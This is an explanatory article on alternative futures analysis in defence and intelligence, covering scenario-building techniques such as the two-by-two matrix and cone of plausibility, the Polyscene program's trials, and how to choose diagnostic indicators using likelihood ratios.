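# Alternative futures and leading indicators in place of single forecasts in defence and intelligence

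## Single forecasts, probability forecasts and sets of futures

Alternative futures analysis is a planning procedure for when nobody can predict events with much confidence. Analysts describe a few different ways events could go, pick observable signs that would be more likely under one than under another, and watch which future the signs support. Armed forces and intelligence agencies use it, as do large companies, which usually call it scenario planning. "Scenario" and "future" both mean a coherent description of one way events could go.

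The obvious alternative to a set of futures is a forecast, which can take two forms. A point forecast names one expected outcome and gives no weight to the others. A probability forecast gives every possible outcome a probability, so that someone can later score it against what happened. A set of futures also names several outcomes but attaches no probabilities to them. The weaknesses of point forecasts are not enough to justify using sets of futures, because probability forecasts are also an option.

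Suppose an army masses on its neighbour's border, and the neighbour's commander has to decide whether to prepare. On the best available judgement, there is a 70% chance that the army is staging a coercive exercise and will go home after making threats, a 20% chance that it will make a limited incursion and seize a strip of land, and a 10% chance that it will launch a full invasion.

The point forecast is that the army will exercise and leave. This is the most likely outcome, and over many such crises the forecast would be right seven times in ten, but it doesn't tell the commander what might happen the other three times. The probability forecast gives the chances of an exercise, an incursion and an invasion. The set of futures consists of three short accounts, each describing what the attacking government wants, what its troops would do first and how long they would take. From these the commander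 might learn that an incursion could come up one valley with the troops already there, while an invasion would need more bridging equipment, fuel and field hospitals than anyone has seen so far. The accounts don't show whether the chance of an invasion is one in ten or one in ten thousand.

### Why the most likely future is a poor guide

Suppose that preparing costs 5 units, in fuel and reservists' time away from their jobs. An invasion that finds the country unprepared costs 100, and preparation avoids that loss entirely. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that preparation does not change the cost of an exercise or an incursion.

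| Future | Probability | Cost if unprepared | Cost if prepared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coercive exercise | 70% | 0 | 5 |
| Limited incursion | 20% | 0 | 5 |
| Full invasion | 10% | 100 | 5 |
| Average, weighted by probability | | 10 | 5 |

A commander who acts on the most likely future does not prepare and has an expected loss of 10, twice the cost of preparing. If invasion has probability p, the expected loss from staying unprepared is 100 × p and preparing costs 5, so preparing is better when p is above 5%. This threshold is the same whether invasion is the most or least likely of the three futures.

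Meteorologists have used this rule for decades. In *Decisions, decisions…!*, Palmer and Richardson (2014) apply it to users of European weather forecasts who can take precautions at cost C against an event that would otherwise cause a loss L. These users should take precautions when the forecast probability exceeds C/L. Palmer and Richardson also measured what users lose by having only a single forecast. For the summer of 2014, they compared how well two products of the European weather centre forecast whether more than 5 millimetres of rain would fall in a day. One was a single high-resolution forecast. The other was an ensemble, a batch of forecasts in which the share of runs with heavy rain serves as the probability. They scored both on a scale where 1 is the value of perfect foresight and 0 is the value of acting only on the long-run frequency of such rain. The ensemble was worth more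 at every ratio of cost to loss. The single forecast was worth nothing to users whose ratio was very low or very high, who would have done better to go by the climate record. The commander's ratio of 0.05 is at the low end.

Palmer and Richardson add that a single forecast gains value when its users "dress" it with the spread of its past errors, which in effect turns it into a probability forecast, though in the medium range the ensemble still did better. A weather service can do this because it forecasts rain every day and has a long record of its errors. Armies mass on any given border only a few times a century, so although the same arithmetic applies to the commander's problem, the 10% is a judgement that nobody can check in the same way.

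The 5% threshold also depends on how much preparation would save. If it would save only 40 of the 100 units, the threshold rises to 12.5% and a 10% chance of invasion no longer justifies preparing. If it would also save 15 units in an incursion, the expected benefit rises by 3 units (20% of 15). Preparing may also change the probabilities, since mobilisation can deter an attacker or frighten one into moving early. In *Making Sense of Transnational Threats*, Fishbein and Treverton (2004) call predictions that provoke such reactions "self-negating prophecies". They chiefly have terrorist groups in mind, but the same problem arises on a border. If the commander mobilises and no invasion follows, it is hard to tell whether the warning was wrong or whether acting on it prevented an invasion.

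Soldiers know that the most likely outcome is a poor basis for preparation, and some ask for the worst case instead. *Testimony of Joseph Nye* (Nye, 1996) describes this request to a commission on intelligence reform. Nye had chaired the National Intelligence Council, which produces the US government's joint intelligence estimates, and had then served as an assistant secretary of defence. In his account, a general tells the analyst not to bother with a best estimate, because the general has to take forces there if the worst happens. The request is sensible for one border, but a country with ten quiet borders, each with a 1% chance of invasion, would spend 50 units on preparing everywhere to avoid an expected loss of 10. A worst-case forecast therefore needs a probability, as a best guess does.

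The probability forecast already contains everything the commander needs for the table above, and a set of futures without numbers does worse on this question, so none of this is yet an argument for scenarios. One rule for choosing without probabilities is to minimise the greatest regret, meaning how much worse a choice turns out than the best choice would have. If the commander prepares and the army goes home, the regret is 5; if the commander waits and the army invades, it is 95. The rule therefore favours preparing, and would do so even if the chance of invasion were one in a million.

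Scenarios need some other justification, and there are three possible ones. First, someone must list the possible outcomes before anyone can assign probabilities to them, and the list may be wrong. Before the Yom Kippur War of 1973, as Fishbein and Treverton recount, Israeli officials believed that Egypt and Syria would not attack until they had regained the means to defeat Israel. That belief excluded an attack with smaller political aims, which is what happened. Estimating the probability of an all-out war more carefully would not have helped. Second, commanders may learn from the probabilities that they should prepare, but not what to prepare for or where to look for the first sign. Third, and this is the argument advocates press hardest, in some situations nobody can supply probabilities that the people concerned would accept.

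### Secrets, mysteries and deep uncertainty

Intelligence officers divide what they do not know into secrets and mysteries. A secret is a fact that somebody knows and that a spy or a satellite could obtain. Nye's example was the size of the warhead on the SS-20, a Soviet missile. A mystery is a question that even the people being spied on cannot answer. His example, in January 1996, was whether Boris Yeltsin would still be in power in a year, which Yeltsin himself did not know. Nye thought that the Cold War had posed many more questions about secrets, and that by then a higher proportion of policymakers' questions were about mysteries, for which open sources were often more useful than stolen documents.

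When an army gathers on a border, the number of its tanks and the amount of fuel beside them are secrets, and so is the order to attack if the government has given it. If the government is undecided and waiting to see how its neighbour and its neighbour's allies respond, whether it will invade is a mystery, and even a perfect spy in the cabinet room could report only that the question was still being argued. Analysts can waste a good deal of effort by treating one as the other. Collecting more facts will in time settle a secret, but Fishbein and Treverton, who call secrets "puzzles", write that information about a mystery gives only clues to the likelihood of the outcomes.

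Politics can also turn a question that looks technical into a mystery. Nye's example was Iran, which he thought would need about ten years to make a nuclear weapon with its own resources. But the collapse of the Soviet Union had put nuclear material and expertise within reach of black markets, and a purchase could shorten that time dramatically. A point forecast of ten years, however careful, would have covered only the case in which Iran relied on its own resources.

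Forecasters can still assign a probability to a mystery. People could have bet on Yeltsin's survival, and forecasting tournaments, in which entrants compete to put accurate probabilities on political events, consist largely of such questions. Fishbein and Treverton accept this, but they add a further class, "complexities", in which many small actors respond to one another under loose rules. The range of outcomes is so wide, and so unlike earlier cases, that they think probabilistic prediction fails as well. Their examples are terrorist networks, but they put battlefields and crisis diplomacy in the same class, which would include the border during a crisis.

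Decision researchers use a broader term for the condition, "deep uncertainty". RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* defines it as a situation in which experts or stakeholders do not know, or cannot agree on, at least one of three things: which model describes the forces at work, which probability distributions to use, or how to value the outcomes. RAND, the American research institute where much of this work began, contrasts its methods with "predict-then-act", in which planners predict what will happen and then choose the best policy for it. Its researchers look instead for a policy that does tolerably well across many plausible futures and that planners can adjust as they learn more.

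Detailed information about the forces does not remove the problem. Robert Lempert, who joined RAND in the mid-1980s, recalls in Scientia's *Dr Robert Lempert* a dispute there over large military simulations. When the British fleet sailed for the Falklands in 1982, sceptics pointed out that the model builders knew both sides' forces in detail and had a month to run their models, and asked them how the battle would go. The builders declined to answer, saying the models were only for "insight". Lempert's colleague Steve Bankes later gave that claim some substance with "exploratory modelling", in which researchers run a simulation under many different assumptions to see which of them matter.

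How much deep uncertainty matters depends on the decision. Suppose one of the commander's staffs thinks the massing resembles earlier exercises and puts the probability of invasion at 2%, while another believes that the government across the border has changed its aims and puts it at 30%. The 5% threshold for preparing lies between the two estimates, so the commander's decision depends on which staff is right. If the estimates were 10% and 30%, the staffs would still disagree, but the commander should prepare on either view. Someone who favours probability forecasts could give the first two estimates equal weight, arrive at 16%, and prepare. That works if someone can defend the equal weights. If the staffs dispute those as well, neither believes the 16%, and the commander arguably learns more from the two explanations and a list of what would show one of them to be wrong.

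### Where the method came from

Herman Kahn joined RAND, then the research arm of the US Air Force, in 1947. He was not a soldier, but Farsight's *The Eccentric World of Herman Kahn* explains that this was no handicap, because nobody had ever fought the kind of war that RAND was studying. Kahn wrote scenarios, or imagined courses of events, in place of the experience that generals lacked. The economist Frank Knight had earlier distinguished risk, where one can calculate the odds, from uncertainty, where one cannot. Scoblic (2020), in *Learning from the Future*, argues that Knight's uncertainty is characterised by the lack of any comparable situation, and reads Kahn's work as a search for substitutes for such situations. Kahn left RAND in 1961 to found the Hudson Institute, a think tank. Mitchell, in *Scenario Planning for the Twenty-first-Century Military Strategist*, says the scenario technique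 was so complicated that it nearly died out in the armed forces before the 1970s.

Indicators came from a different field, warning intelligence. During the Cold War, Western warning staffs kept lists of the steps that the Soviet Union and its allies would probably have to take before an attack, such as calling up reservists or moving ammunition forward, and checked reports against them. The lists were meant to warn of one feared future, war, so they did not need a set of alternatives.

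Ted Newland recalled in Harvard Business Review (2013) that the oil company Shell told him in the 1960s to think about the future, with no real indication of what anyone wanted from him. He and Jimmy Davidson, who became Shell's first overall head of planning in 1967, began the work that led to the company's oil scenarios of the 1970s, which are still the success story that advocates of scenarios mention most.

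The CIA came to the method through its mistakes. Many of the techniques were old, Fishbein and Treverton write, but American intelligence agencies came to regard them as essential only in the 1990s. The agencies call them "alternative analysis". They include devil's advocacy, in which an analyst must argue against the prevailing view, and alternative scenarios, which analysts build from the interaction of the underlying forces, or drivers, that shape the outcome. Douglas MacEachin, a senior CIA manager, pressed analysts to spell out the assumptions behind their conclusions. According to *Review of Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, he also wanted them to pay more attention to alerting policymakers when changed circumstances made an alternative scenario more likely, which links scenarios to lists of indicators.

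In the surprises that gave the movement its force, people had one future in mind and interpreted the evidence to fit it. Before India's nuclear tests of 1998, American analysts assumed that Indian leaders, like many Western politicians, would not carry out a risky campaign promise. In 1940, French intelligence expected the main German attack to come through the plains of Belgium. That expectation helped to blind the general staff to aerial photographs of pontoon bridges being built near the Ardennes and to reconnaissance flights that closely matched the later invasion route. But these failures were chosen after the fact, so they do not show how often a single firm expectation turned out to be right.

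Fishbein and Treverton thought in 2004 that the agencies still used the techniques sporadically and that their effect was unclear. They took some encouragement from an estimate that a third of American companies used scenarios at least occasionally, but this is weak evidence because companies also pay for point forecasts. They also note that a busy policymaker who wanted an answer and received several possibilities may suspect the analysts of protecting themselves. That suspicion is reasonable when nobody says which signs would count for or against each future, because such a set of futures can never turn out wrong.

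### Four working steps

The full procedure has four steps. Analysts first build the set of futures, which in the border case are exercise, incursion and invasion. They then choose indicators. Tanks near the frontier are a poor indicator because all three futures include them, while field hospitals stocked with blood are far better. Next, they shift their belief towards the futures that make the observed signs more likely. If they start from probabilities, Bayes' rule gives the exact size of the shift. Last, they decide whether to begin preparations, which requires someone to have settled in advance what sign or probability will trigger them.

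The final step is the easiest to leave out. Fishbein and Treverton describe a secret report that senior US Navy officers wrote early in 1941 on the possibility, which then seemed somewhat outlandish, of a torpedo attack by carrier-launched aircraft. Other senior officials read it with interest and put it away. It does not appear to have influenced anyone's thinking in the days before Pearl Harbor, when even a modest increase in readiness could have made a significant difference.

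## Building a small set of distinct futures

In *The current state of scenario development* (2007), Bishop, Hines and Collins counted 23 techniques for building scenarios. They believed that one of these, the two-by-two matrix, had become so popular that most practitioners did not know there were others. To use it, analysts choose two important uncertainties, give each two possible outcomes, and write a story for each of the four combinations.

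The matrix appears in the CIA's *A Tradecraft Primer*, a manual of structured analytic techniques. These are written, step-by-step procedures meant to expose an analyst's reasoning and reduce bias. The Defense Intelligence Agency has a similar quadrant technique for generating hypotheses. The earlier example of the threatened border can also illustrate the CIA's steps.

### The matrix step by step

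Analysts first settle the question, usually by interviewing experts and officials. A defence ministry deciding what the army should buy might ask what military pressure a neighbouring country will put on the border over the next five years. A scenario matrix works poorly for predicting whether the neighbour will attack this month, because few drivers change much in a month.

A group that includes outsiders then lists the drivers. For the border these might be what the neighbour's government wants, whether the country's main ally would send troops, how far the neighbour gets with rearming, the price of the gas it exports, and the ageing of its population. Military planners often leave the political drivers vague. Heath and Lane (2019), in *Science-Based Scenario Design*, blame this for many implausible defence scenarios. They recommend taking political drivers from research on the causes of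 war, which has found, for instance, that disputes tend to draw in other states.

Next the group ranks the drivers by importance and uncertainty. SOIF (2019), a British foresight organisation, draws this ranking as a grid. Very important drivers that are hard to predict are "critical uncertainties", and the matrix uses two of them. Important but predictable drivers, such as ageing, go into all four stories unchanged.

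Suppose the group chooses the neighbour's aims and the ally's response as its two axes. It must then choose the ends of each axis. Labelling the neighbour's aims "friendly" and "hostile" would make half the matrix useless, because a country doesn't need to buy weapons against a friendly neighbour. The group therefore contrasts a neighbour that wants concessions with one that wants to install a different government, and an ally that sends troops within days with one that hesitates for weeks.

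| | Ally sends troops within days | Ally hesitates for weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbour wants concessions | Yearly exercises on the border, each ending in talks | A quick seizure of one valley, then an offer to negotiate |
| Neighbour wants a different government | Years of sabotage, bribery and cyberattacks, kept too small to bring in the ally | Full invasion |

The commander's list already included the exercise, the incursion and the invasion, but not the campaign of sabotage. The group found that one because filling in the matrix meant considering what an ambitious neighbour would do if it expected the ally to fight. This is the best argument for crossing drivers rather than listing whatever futures come to mind.

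The group then writes up each cell as a story of how the present could turn into that future. In the sabotage story, a power station burns in the second year and investigators cannot say why. In the third year, a party that wants to leave the alliance doubles its vote with money from abroad. By the fifth year, the ally's voters are wondering why they should defend a country that can't agree on who is attacking it. A minister learns more about what to guard from these details than from the phrase "hybrid threat".

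The last step is to work out what the futures imply for the ministry's decisions. Border radar and drones would help in all four futures, so the ministry can buy them without knowing which is coming. Anti-tank mines help mainly in an invasion, and guards for power stations mainly against sabotage. The ministry may also be able to influence one of the axes. If it persuades the ally to keep a battalion near the border, the ally is less likely to hesitate, but an ambitious neighbour may then just choose sabotage instead of invasion.

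The four cells are useful only if the two axes can vary independently. If the neighbour's aims grow whenever the ally looks weak, the country will mostly face exercises or an invasion, and the other two stories will describe combinations that hardly ever occur. Before writing the stories, analysts can check for this by asking whether knowing the outcome of one driver would change what they expect of the other.

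### Starting from a baseline

To use the cone of plausibility, which needs no axes, analysts list the drivers, state an assumption about each, and write the baseline scenario that follows. They write alternatives by changing one or more assumptions and working out what else would change. Onkal's worked example is about what leaving the European Union in 2017 would mean for the United Kingdom by 2020, with drivers such as trade, immigration and British influence in the world. An analyst whose baseline assumed a fall in trade with Europe might write one alternative in which trade held up.

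This suits an organisation that already has an official expectation, because it shows which assumptions that expectation depends on. According to Alberta CoLab's *Cone of Plausibility*, a group can also include as many uncertainties as it likes, whereas the matrix allows only two. The baseline also helps the group account for ordinary continuity. Bishop and colleagues point out that the world of 2007 looked more like the 1950s than futurists had expected, despite nuclear power and the internet, which qualifies Herman Kahn's reported saying that "The most likely future isn't".

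The drawback is that the alternatives may not differ much. In *Scenario generation and scenario quality using the cone of plausibility*, Dhami, Wicke and Önkal trained people in the method and asked them what might happen in the six months after a Turkish ban on Syrian refugees. Participants wrote three scenarios on average, in effect a baseline, a best case and a worst case. The scenarios scored higher on coherence than on completeness, plausibility or relevance, so a coherent scenario may still leave out much of what matters. Best and worst cases also differ mainly in how desirable they are. On the border, sabotage and invasion are both bad but require different purchases, and a planner who asks for one worst case will probably hear about only one of them.

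### Starting from every combination

In morphological analysis, analysts make a column for each driver, list its possible states underneath, and form a scenario by taking one state from each column. Bishop and colleagues treat the two-by-two matrix as a special case of this, with two columns of two states. They think it is "devilishly hard" to capture the uncertainties of the future in two dimensions. But five drivers with three states each give 243 combinations, too many to write up or read as stories.

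Most of the work therefore goes into removing combinations that contradict themselves. Analysts compare states in pairs, which takes 90 comparisons for five columns of three states. Each pair they rule out removes 27 combinations, because the other three columns can take any of their 3 × 3 × 3 states. If the ministry decides that the neighbour can't finish rearming when gas prices have collapsed, that one judgement removes a ninth of the table. If the judgement is wrong, because a rich patron pays for the tanks, the analysts have discarded all 27 futures without examining them.

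Cross-impact balance analysis uses finer pairwise judgements. Analysts rate how strongly each state promotes or inhibits every other, and a program keeps only the combinations in which each variable's state is the one most favoured by the combined influence of the others. For the Cascade Institute's *Polycrisis Core Model v2.5 technical synopsis of results* (2025), a Canadian team applied this method to the state of the world in 2040. The team rated the influences between 45 states of 11 variables, then used ScenarioWizard software to search up to about five million possible combinations. A rating of zero could mean that one state barely affects another, that the effects cancel out, or that the team was too uncertain to judge. The software treats all three as no influence, so some of the team's uncertainty entered the results as a judgement that there was no influence.

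### Starting from the plan

A force can do well in every scenario on an official list and badly just outside it. The Australian defence scientists Bowden, Pincombe and Williams tried to measure this in *Feasible Scenario Spaces*. They picture all possible futures as a space with a dimension for each major uncertainty, such as terrain, the civilian population and the threat. An official scenario is a point or a small patch in that space. They start from each scenario and move outwards along each dimension until the force can no longer succeed at acceptable risk. The region inside that boundary is the force's feasible scenario space. They consider the reasons a force fails at the boundary more informative than the size of the region.

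Bowden and colleagues illustrate this with invented scores for ways of providing fire support to troops. One option drew on the whole joint force, another on two land-based systems, and a third on mortars and a ship-launched loitering munition, a kind of drone that circles until it finds a target. All three met the needs of a scenario taken from a 1986 defence review, in which an enemy made small raids on Australia's northern coast. The joint force did best in a conventional comparison, but the two land-based systems did best when they compared the areas covered. They also considered a war in the Middle East at least 500 kilometres inland, where naval guns are no use.

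The size of the region depends on how analysts scale and weight the dimensions, and a large region of unlikely futures may be worth less than a small region of likely ones. In the original sketch of the idea, the only option that covers all the official scenarios covers much less of the space than the other options. Dowse, in *Scenario Planning Methodology for Future Conflict*, adds that Australian Army experts supplied the dimensions with land warfare in mind, and doubts that the method would work as well for information warfare, where many variables depend on one another.

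RAND researchers also begin with the plan, but use a computer to find the scenarios. Parker, Srinivasan, Lempert and colleagues (2015) studied this technique, called "scenario discovery", in *Evaluating simulation-derived scenarios for effective decision support*. Suppose the ministry runs its defence plan through 10,000 simulated wars, varying the warning time, the weather, the ally's arrival and the enemy's bridging equipment. It marks the runs in which the plan fails. A statistical algorithm then looks for a short description that fits most of the failures, perhaps "less than four days' warning, and an ally that takes more than three weeks". That description is the scenario. It is sure to be relevant to the plan, but it is only as reliable as the simulation, and RAND's model builders had declined to predict even the Falklands battle.

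### How many futures, and whether they may overlap

Scenario workshops usually produce three to five stories, according to *Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026). In *The Scenario Culture*, Wheatcroft, Wynn and colleagues (2019) treat the small number as part of the definition of scenario analysis. The reasons for it are mostly practical. Someone has to write each future, test plans against it and watch for signs of it, and a minister has to remember it months later. Two futures easily become the good one and the bad one. With three, readers are tempted to treat the middle one as a point forecast, which the exercise was supposed to avoid. Four also happens to fit the two-by-two matrix.

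A set this small leaves out most possible futures. The cells of a matrix cover every case only in the narrow sense that the ally must either come quickly or not. Suppose the ministry's list had five drivers with two outcomes each. That makes 32 combinations, eight in each cell. To write a story, the group must decide what happens to rearmament, gas prices and the rest, so each story describes only one of the eight combinations in its cell. The four stories leave out the other 28, which a reader who sees a tidy two-by-two table can easily forget. The stories may also be too similar. Carlsen, Eriksson and colleagues (2016), in *Systematic exploration of scenario spaces*, propose a method for checking whole sets, because a set can be too conservative or unbalanced even when each scenario in it is sound.

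Futures can overlap unless analysts plan to assign probabilities to them. The probabilities add up to 100% only if exactly one of the futures must happen. Bishop and colleagues describe the probability tree, which guarantees this. The tree branches at each uncertain event, and the probability of reaching an end point is the product of the probabilities along the way. The border futures currently overlap, because an incursion can grow into an invasion and sabotage can come before either. The ministry could fix this by defining each future by the worst event that has happened by a set date, and adding a category for all other outcomes. That category needs a deliberately chosen share of the probability, because people tend to assign too much to vivid stories.

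Overlap between futures does less harm when they aren't assigned probabilities. A planner who only wants to know whether the army could cope may well examine both an incursion and an invasion that grows out of it. But the two futures share their early events, so an observer can't use those events to tell which one is under way.

### Shocks outside the set

A harder objection is that the events that matter most will not be in any set. *Wildcard scenarios* (2026), from the Australian defence commentary site The Strategist, applies this objection to the matrix in particular. It argues that projecting trends and crossing two of them may work well for population or climate over ten to twenty years, but that trends are poor guides to shocks over the next few years. It recommends using extreme events instead, such as a solar flare that destroys satellite communications or a large accident in synthetic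 biology.

One objection is that shocks always have early signs, so an alert analyst could have drawn them from trends. The article accepts this but considers it irrelevant, because the purpose is to test decisions, not to predict. This is a fair answer, but it also weakens the article's own remedy. Once planners have written down the solar flare, it is one more scenario in the set, and the next shock may be something else. The advice about how to use extreme scenarios still holds. Planners ask what they would regret not having done, and pick the actions that recur across many shocks, such as holding spare parts or practising without satellites. These actions may also help against a shock that nobody listed.

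Another reply is to search for surprises more deliberately. McKinsey's *The use and abuse of scenarios* recommends asking what would have to be true for a given outcome to emerge. Bishop and colleagues describe an extreme version, in which John Anderson of NASA used to ask engineers to imagine a one-day mission to Jupiter, far beyond the reach of any existing rocket, and work backwards through the technologies it would have required. This got them past the small improvements they would otherwise have proposed. A ministry could similarly suppose that its capital has fallen without a shot being fired and ask how it happened.

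In defence, surprise is often deliberate. Dowse stresses that an adversary, unlike the weather, will look for the course of action that the other side considers least likely. He therefore wants planners to select scenarios for plausibility and not just probability. He describes work by Pincombe's team on "adversarial scenario analysis", in which planners choose a strategy and then alter the scenario until the strategy fails. Planners can use this to find weaknesses that an enemy might also find, but only among the moves they can imagine.

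A small set of futures cannot cover every possibility. Fishbein and Treverton, in their work for the CIA's Sherman Kent Center, concluded that analysts should make considering alternatives a continuing habit of wariness more than a tool to use when needed. A border ministry might, for example, keep an "anything else" row on its list and have someone report every month on events that fit none of the listed futures.

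### Shell and the oil embargo

Advocates of scenarios usually answer doubts about them with the story of Shell. In the early 1970s most oil companies expected supply and demand to keep growing smoothly. Pierre Wack and his colleagues in Shell's planning group studied the business from the producing countries' side and asked why governments that already earned more than they could spend would keep raising output. Their scenarios ranged from producers restricting supply to continued growth with no crisis. In October 1973 war broke out between Egypt and Israel, Arab producers imposed an embargo, and prices soared. Shell's managers had already thought through a disruption of that kind.

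Shell's scenarios dealt with producers' revenues and the supply of oil, and did not predict the war. Abdelwahed and colleagues, who use Shell as a teaching example, say they added the war and the embargo themselves. The set did include a crisis, but this proves little because it also included a future without one, so it would have contained something like the outcome either way. The test is whether the scenarios led Shell to act differently before October 1973 or faster afterwards.

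Futures Garden's *Scenario Planning* notes that scholars dispute whether the scenarios caused Shell's later success. This is hard to establish because no comparable company ran the same business without scenarios, and much of the story comes from people who took part. Firms whose scenarios missed the 1973 oil crisis also had no reason to publish them. Shell has used scenarios for more than fifty years, which suggests that its managers find them useful, but companies also keep other practices that long without evidence that they work.

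In his own account, Wack distinguished "first-generation" scenarios, which merely set out alternatives, from "second-generation" ones, which changed how executives saw their business. To write the second kind, planners had to learn what the executives assumed and what they could not imagine. If he was right, planners who have never spoken to the minister would achieve little, even with a good scenario matrix.

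### Futures generated by machine

Workshops are slow, and a group that spent two days writing four scenarios will not repeat the work each time the news changes, so several research teams have tried to automate it. IBM's Scenario Planning Advisor, which Abdelwahed and colleagues consider the closest system to their own, builds chains of events, ranks them by likelihood and groups similar chains into scenarios. Other teams have used large language models to draft the scenarios. Abdelwahed and colleagues object that these drafts read smoothly but often contradict themselves. However, the studies they cite are from 2024 and 2025, and newer models have since overtaken the ones tested.

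Polyscene, a program published in October 2026, works from a list of rules. An analyst writes down the starting situation, the events that could happen, what each event requires and changes, and what each actor wants. The analyst also names the drivers and sets the maximum number of events in a story. The program then searches every chain of events that the rules permit within that limit.

What makes a scenario distinct is a simple test: two stories count as different only if they end with different values on the analyst's drivers. In the Shell example the drivers are whether the oil producers act together and whether the region is at war. A story in which war breaks out and then the producers split ends in the same place as one in which the producers split first, so the program returns only one of them. A story must also meet four conditions of its own:

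- No state along the way contains a contradiction, such as an embargo by producers who have fallen out.
- Something the organisation cares about ends up changed.
- The drivers end somewhere other than where the organisation expects.
- Every action serves its actor or answers another's move, and the events connect.

In the Shell example, a limit of three events allows 14 possible chains, including the empty chain in which nothing happens. Only two scenarios remain, one with an embargo and the other with a peaceful split among producers followed by growth. A split producers' group in a region at war would need a fourth event, which exceeds the limit.

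Abdelwahed and colleagues tried the program on war among China, Iran, Israel, Russia, Ukraine and the United States, starting from the situation on 1 January 2021. The drivers were whether each of the 15 pairs of countries was at war. A script used one week of machine-coded news to decide which pairs were tense or hostile. With five events, the program found eight outcomes, and five pairs fought in at least one of them. By 1 January 2026, three of the five had fought: Russia and Ukraine, Iran and Israel, and Iran and the United States. Iran had not fought Ukraine, and Russia had not fought the United States. None of the ten pairs that stayed at peace in all eight outcomes went to war.

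Five pairs picked at random would include all three real wars only about 2% of the time. But random picking is a weak baseline, because anyone who followed the news in January 2021 would have put those three pairs near the top of a list. Russia and Ukraine, for example, had been in conflict in the Donbas since 2014. The researchers also chose the six countries and wrote the rules after they knew who had fought. They counted any exchange of strikes as a war, so two days of strikes between Iran and the United States qualified. They present the comparison as an illustration and not as a standalone test, and it supports little more than that. A list drawn up today for the next five years would be much better evidence.

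The limit on events also affects which futures the program can reach. Within five events, it could not reach one in which Russia fought Ukraine while the United States fought Iran, as happened in June 2025. That combination appeared at seven events, by which point the number of outcomes had grown from eight to eleven.

A second trial covered four shipping routes: the Suez and Panama canals, the port of Baltimore and the Strait of Hormuz. The drivers were whether the route was closed, whether container lines had diverted, and whether a manufacturer had halted a production line. The program returned three outcomes for each route, twelve in all. By the start of 2026, three had occurred, one each at Suez, Panama and Baltimore, and eight had not, including all three for Hormuz. The researchers did not count the remaining outcome, the blocking of the Suez Canal by the *Ever Given* in March 2021,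 because they had used it to set the program's thresholds.

The program missed the factory stoppages of January 2024, when Tesla, Volvo Cars and others paused plants in Europe because ships were avoiding the Red Sea. Under its rules, a stoppage took more than five events to reach. For Panama, it found that a shipping line would divert, but it sent the ships through the Strait of Magellan after a blockage. Drought had actually lowered the canal's water level, and the shipping company Maersk moved containers across the country by rail. The rules did not include a railway, so the program could not have produced that outcome with any budget.

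The program's Suez futures included one in which ships diverted while the canal was open, as happened from December 2023. In that future, though, ships divert because of an obstruction, which the authorities later clear. The real cause was attacks on ships in the Red Sea, so a manufacturer relying on that story would have been watching for a grounded ship.

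## Choosing indicators that tell the futures apart

Once a group has written its futures, it chooses indicators, the signs it will watch for. The right indicators depend on the set of futures as well as on the enemy. A sign that distinguishes an invasion from a quiet month may not help distinguish an invasion from a bluff. The commander's futures are again an exercise, an incursion and an invasion. Each is defined by the worst event before the end of next month, so they cannot overlap.

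### Making the list

Analysts take one future at a time, imagine that it has already happened, and work backwards. If the army invaded on the 30th, its vehicles had fuel on the 29th, so in the weeks before that somebody loaded fuel onto trains. For each step the analysts ask who could have seen it and how early. A first attempt for the invasion might look like this, with invented times:

| Step before an invasion | Who could see it | How early |
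|---|---|---|
| Railway takes wagons away from grain exporters | Grain traders, railway staff | 5 weeks |
| Army calls up reservists | Employers, families, local newspapers | 4 weeks |
| Bridging units leave their home bases | Satellites | 2 weeks |
| Field hospitals receive blood | Medical suppliers, a spy in the health ministry | 1 week |
| Front-line units stop using their radios | Listening posts | Hours |

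*Indicators* (2012), a set of Pherson Associates training slides for law enforcement analysts, advises groups to brainstorm indicators across political, economic, social and military life, and to borrow from lists that others made for similar cases. The group then checks for duplicates and decides which indicators its collectors should look for first.

The commander's staff does the same for the incursion and the exercise. The exercise is easy to neglect because nobody fears it, but it has signs too, such as a published closing date, ammunition left behind in the depots, or soldiers who have booked trains home. *Indicators or Signposts of Change*, a summary of the CIA's version of the method, recommends two lists for every hypothesis, one of signs that it is coming about and one of signs that it isn't. Analysts who keep only a list of signs of invasion will find nothing on it that could make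 them less alarmed.

An indicator must be observable, and the agency must have a way to collect the observation. "The president decides to attack" usually fails on both counts. An indicator must also be reliable, meaning that two analysts who see the same thing record the same answer. Pherson Associates ask what "nervous" or "abnormal" would mean on a list, but their own list of signs of a drug laboratory includes abnormal use of electricity. It also includes exhaust fans running in cold weather, which any passing officer can check.

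The sign must come early enough for someone to act on it. If the commander needs ten days to mobilise, blood and radio silence come too late for that decision, though the commander could still respond to them by sending gun crews to their posts. Finally, the sign must be diagnostic, meaning that it tells the futures apart.

If analysts can measure a sign, they can set a warning level in advance. Pherson Associates show a chart of a country's foreign reserves from late 1992 to early 1995 with a warning line. Analysts have to grade the signs they can't measure. A grid for Zambia from 1984 to 1986 rates about two dozen signs of political instability, from food shortages to rumours of coup plotting, on a five-step scale each quarter. A reader can see at a glance which signs are getting worse.

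### Why an alarming sign may be worthless

The likelihood ratio measures how diagnostic a sign is. It is the probability of seeing the sign under one future divided by the probability of seeing it under another. Zlotnick's *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis* describes CIA research in which analysts judged this ratio for each new report. If troops are twice as likely to deploy to a border when war is imminent as when it isn't, the ratio is 2, and the analyst multiplies the earlier odds of war by 2 to get the new odds.

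For the border, the staff might estimate how often each sign would appear under each future:

| Sign | Exercise | Incursion | Invasion | Ratio, invasion to exercise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks gather near the frontier | 95% | 95% | 95% | 1 |
| President threatens war on television | 90% | 90% | 90% | 1 |
| Army calls up reservists | 20% | 30% | 90% | 4.5 |
| Field hospitals receive blood | 2% | 20% | 80% | 40 |

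The commander began with a 10% chance of invasion and a 70% chance of an exercise, or odds of 1 to 7. Tanks are equally likely in both cases, so seeing them doesn't change the odds. Neither does the president's speech, although it will get press coverage and may alarm the cabinet. Blood supplies are 40 times as likely before an invasion as before an exercise, so seeing them moves the odds to 40 to 7, or nearly 6 to 1 in favour of invasion. They are much less useful for separating an invasion from an incursion, because they are only 4 times as likely before an invasion. The staff needs other signs for that pair, such as how many bridges the army has brought.

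Police lists also include indicators that fit more than one explanation. Pherson Associates list a decline in violence between gangs as a sign that one gang has come to dominate a district, but violence would probably also fall if the gangs were breaking up. Evidence that shopkeepers all pay protection money to the same gang would distinguish the two explanations much better.

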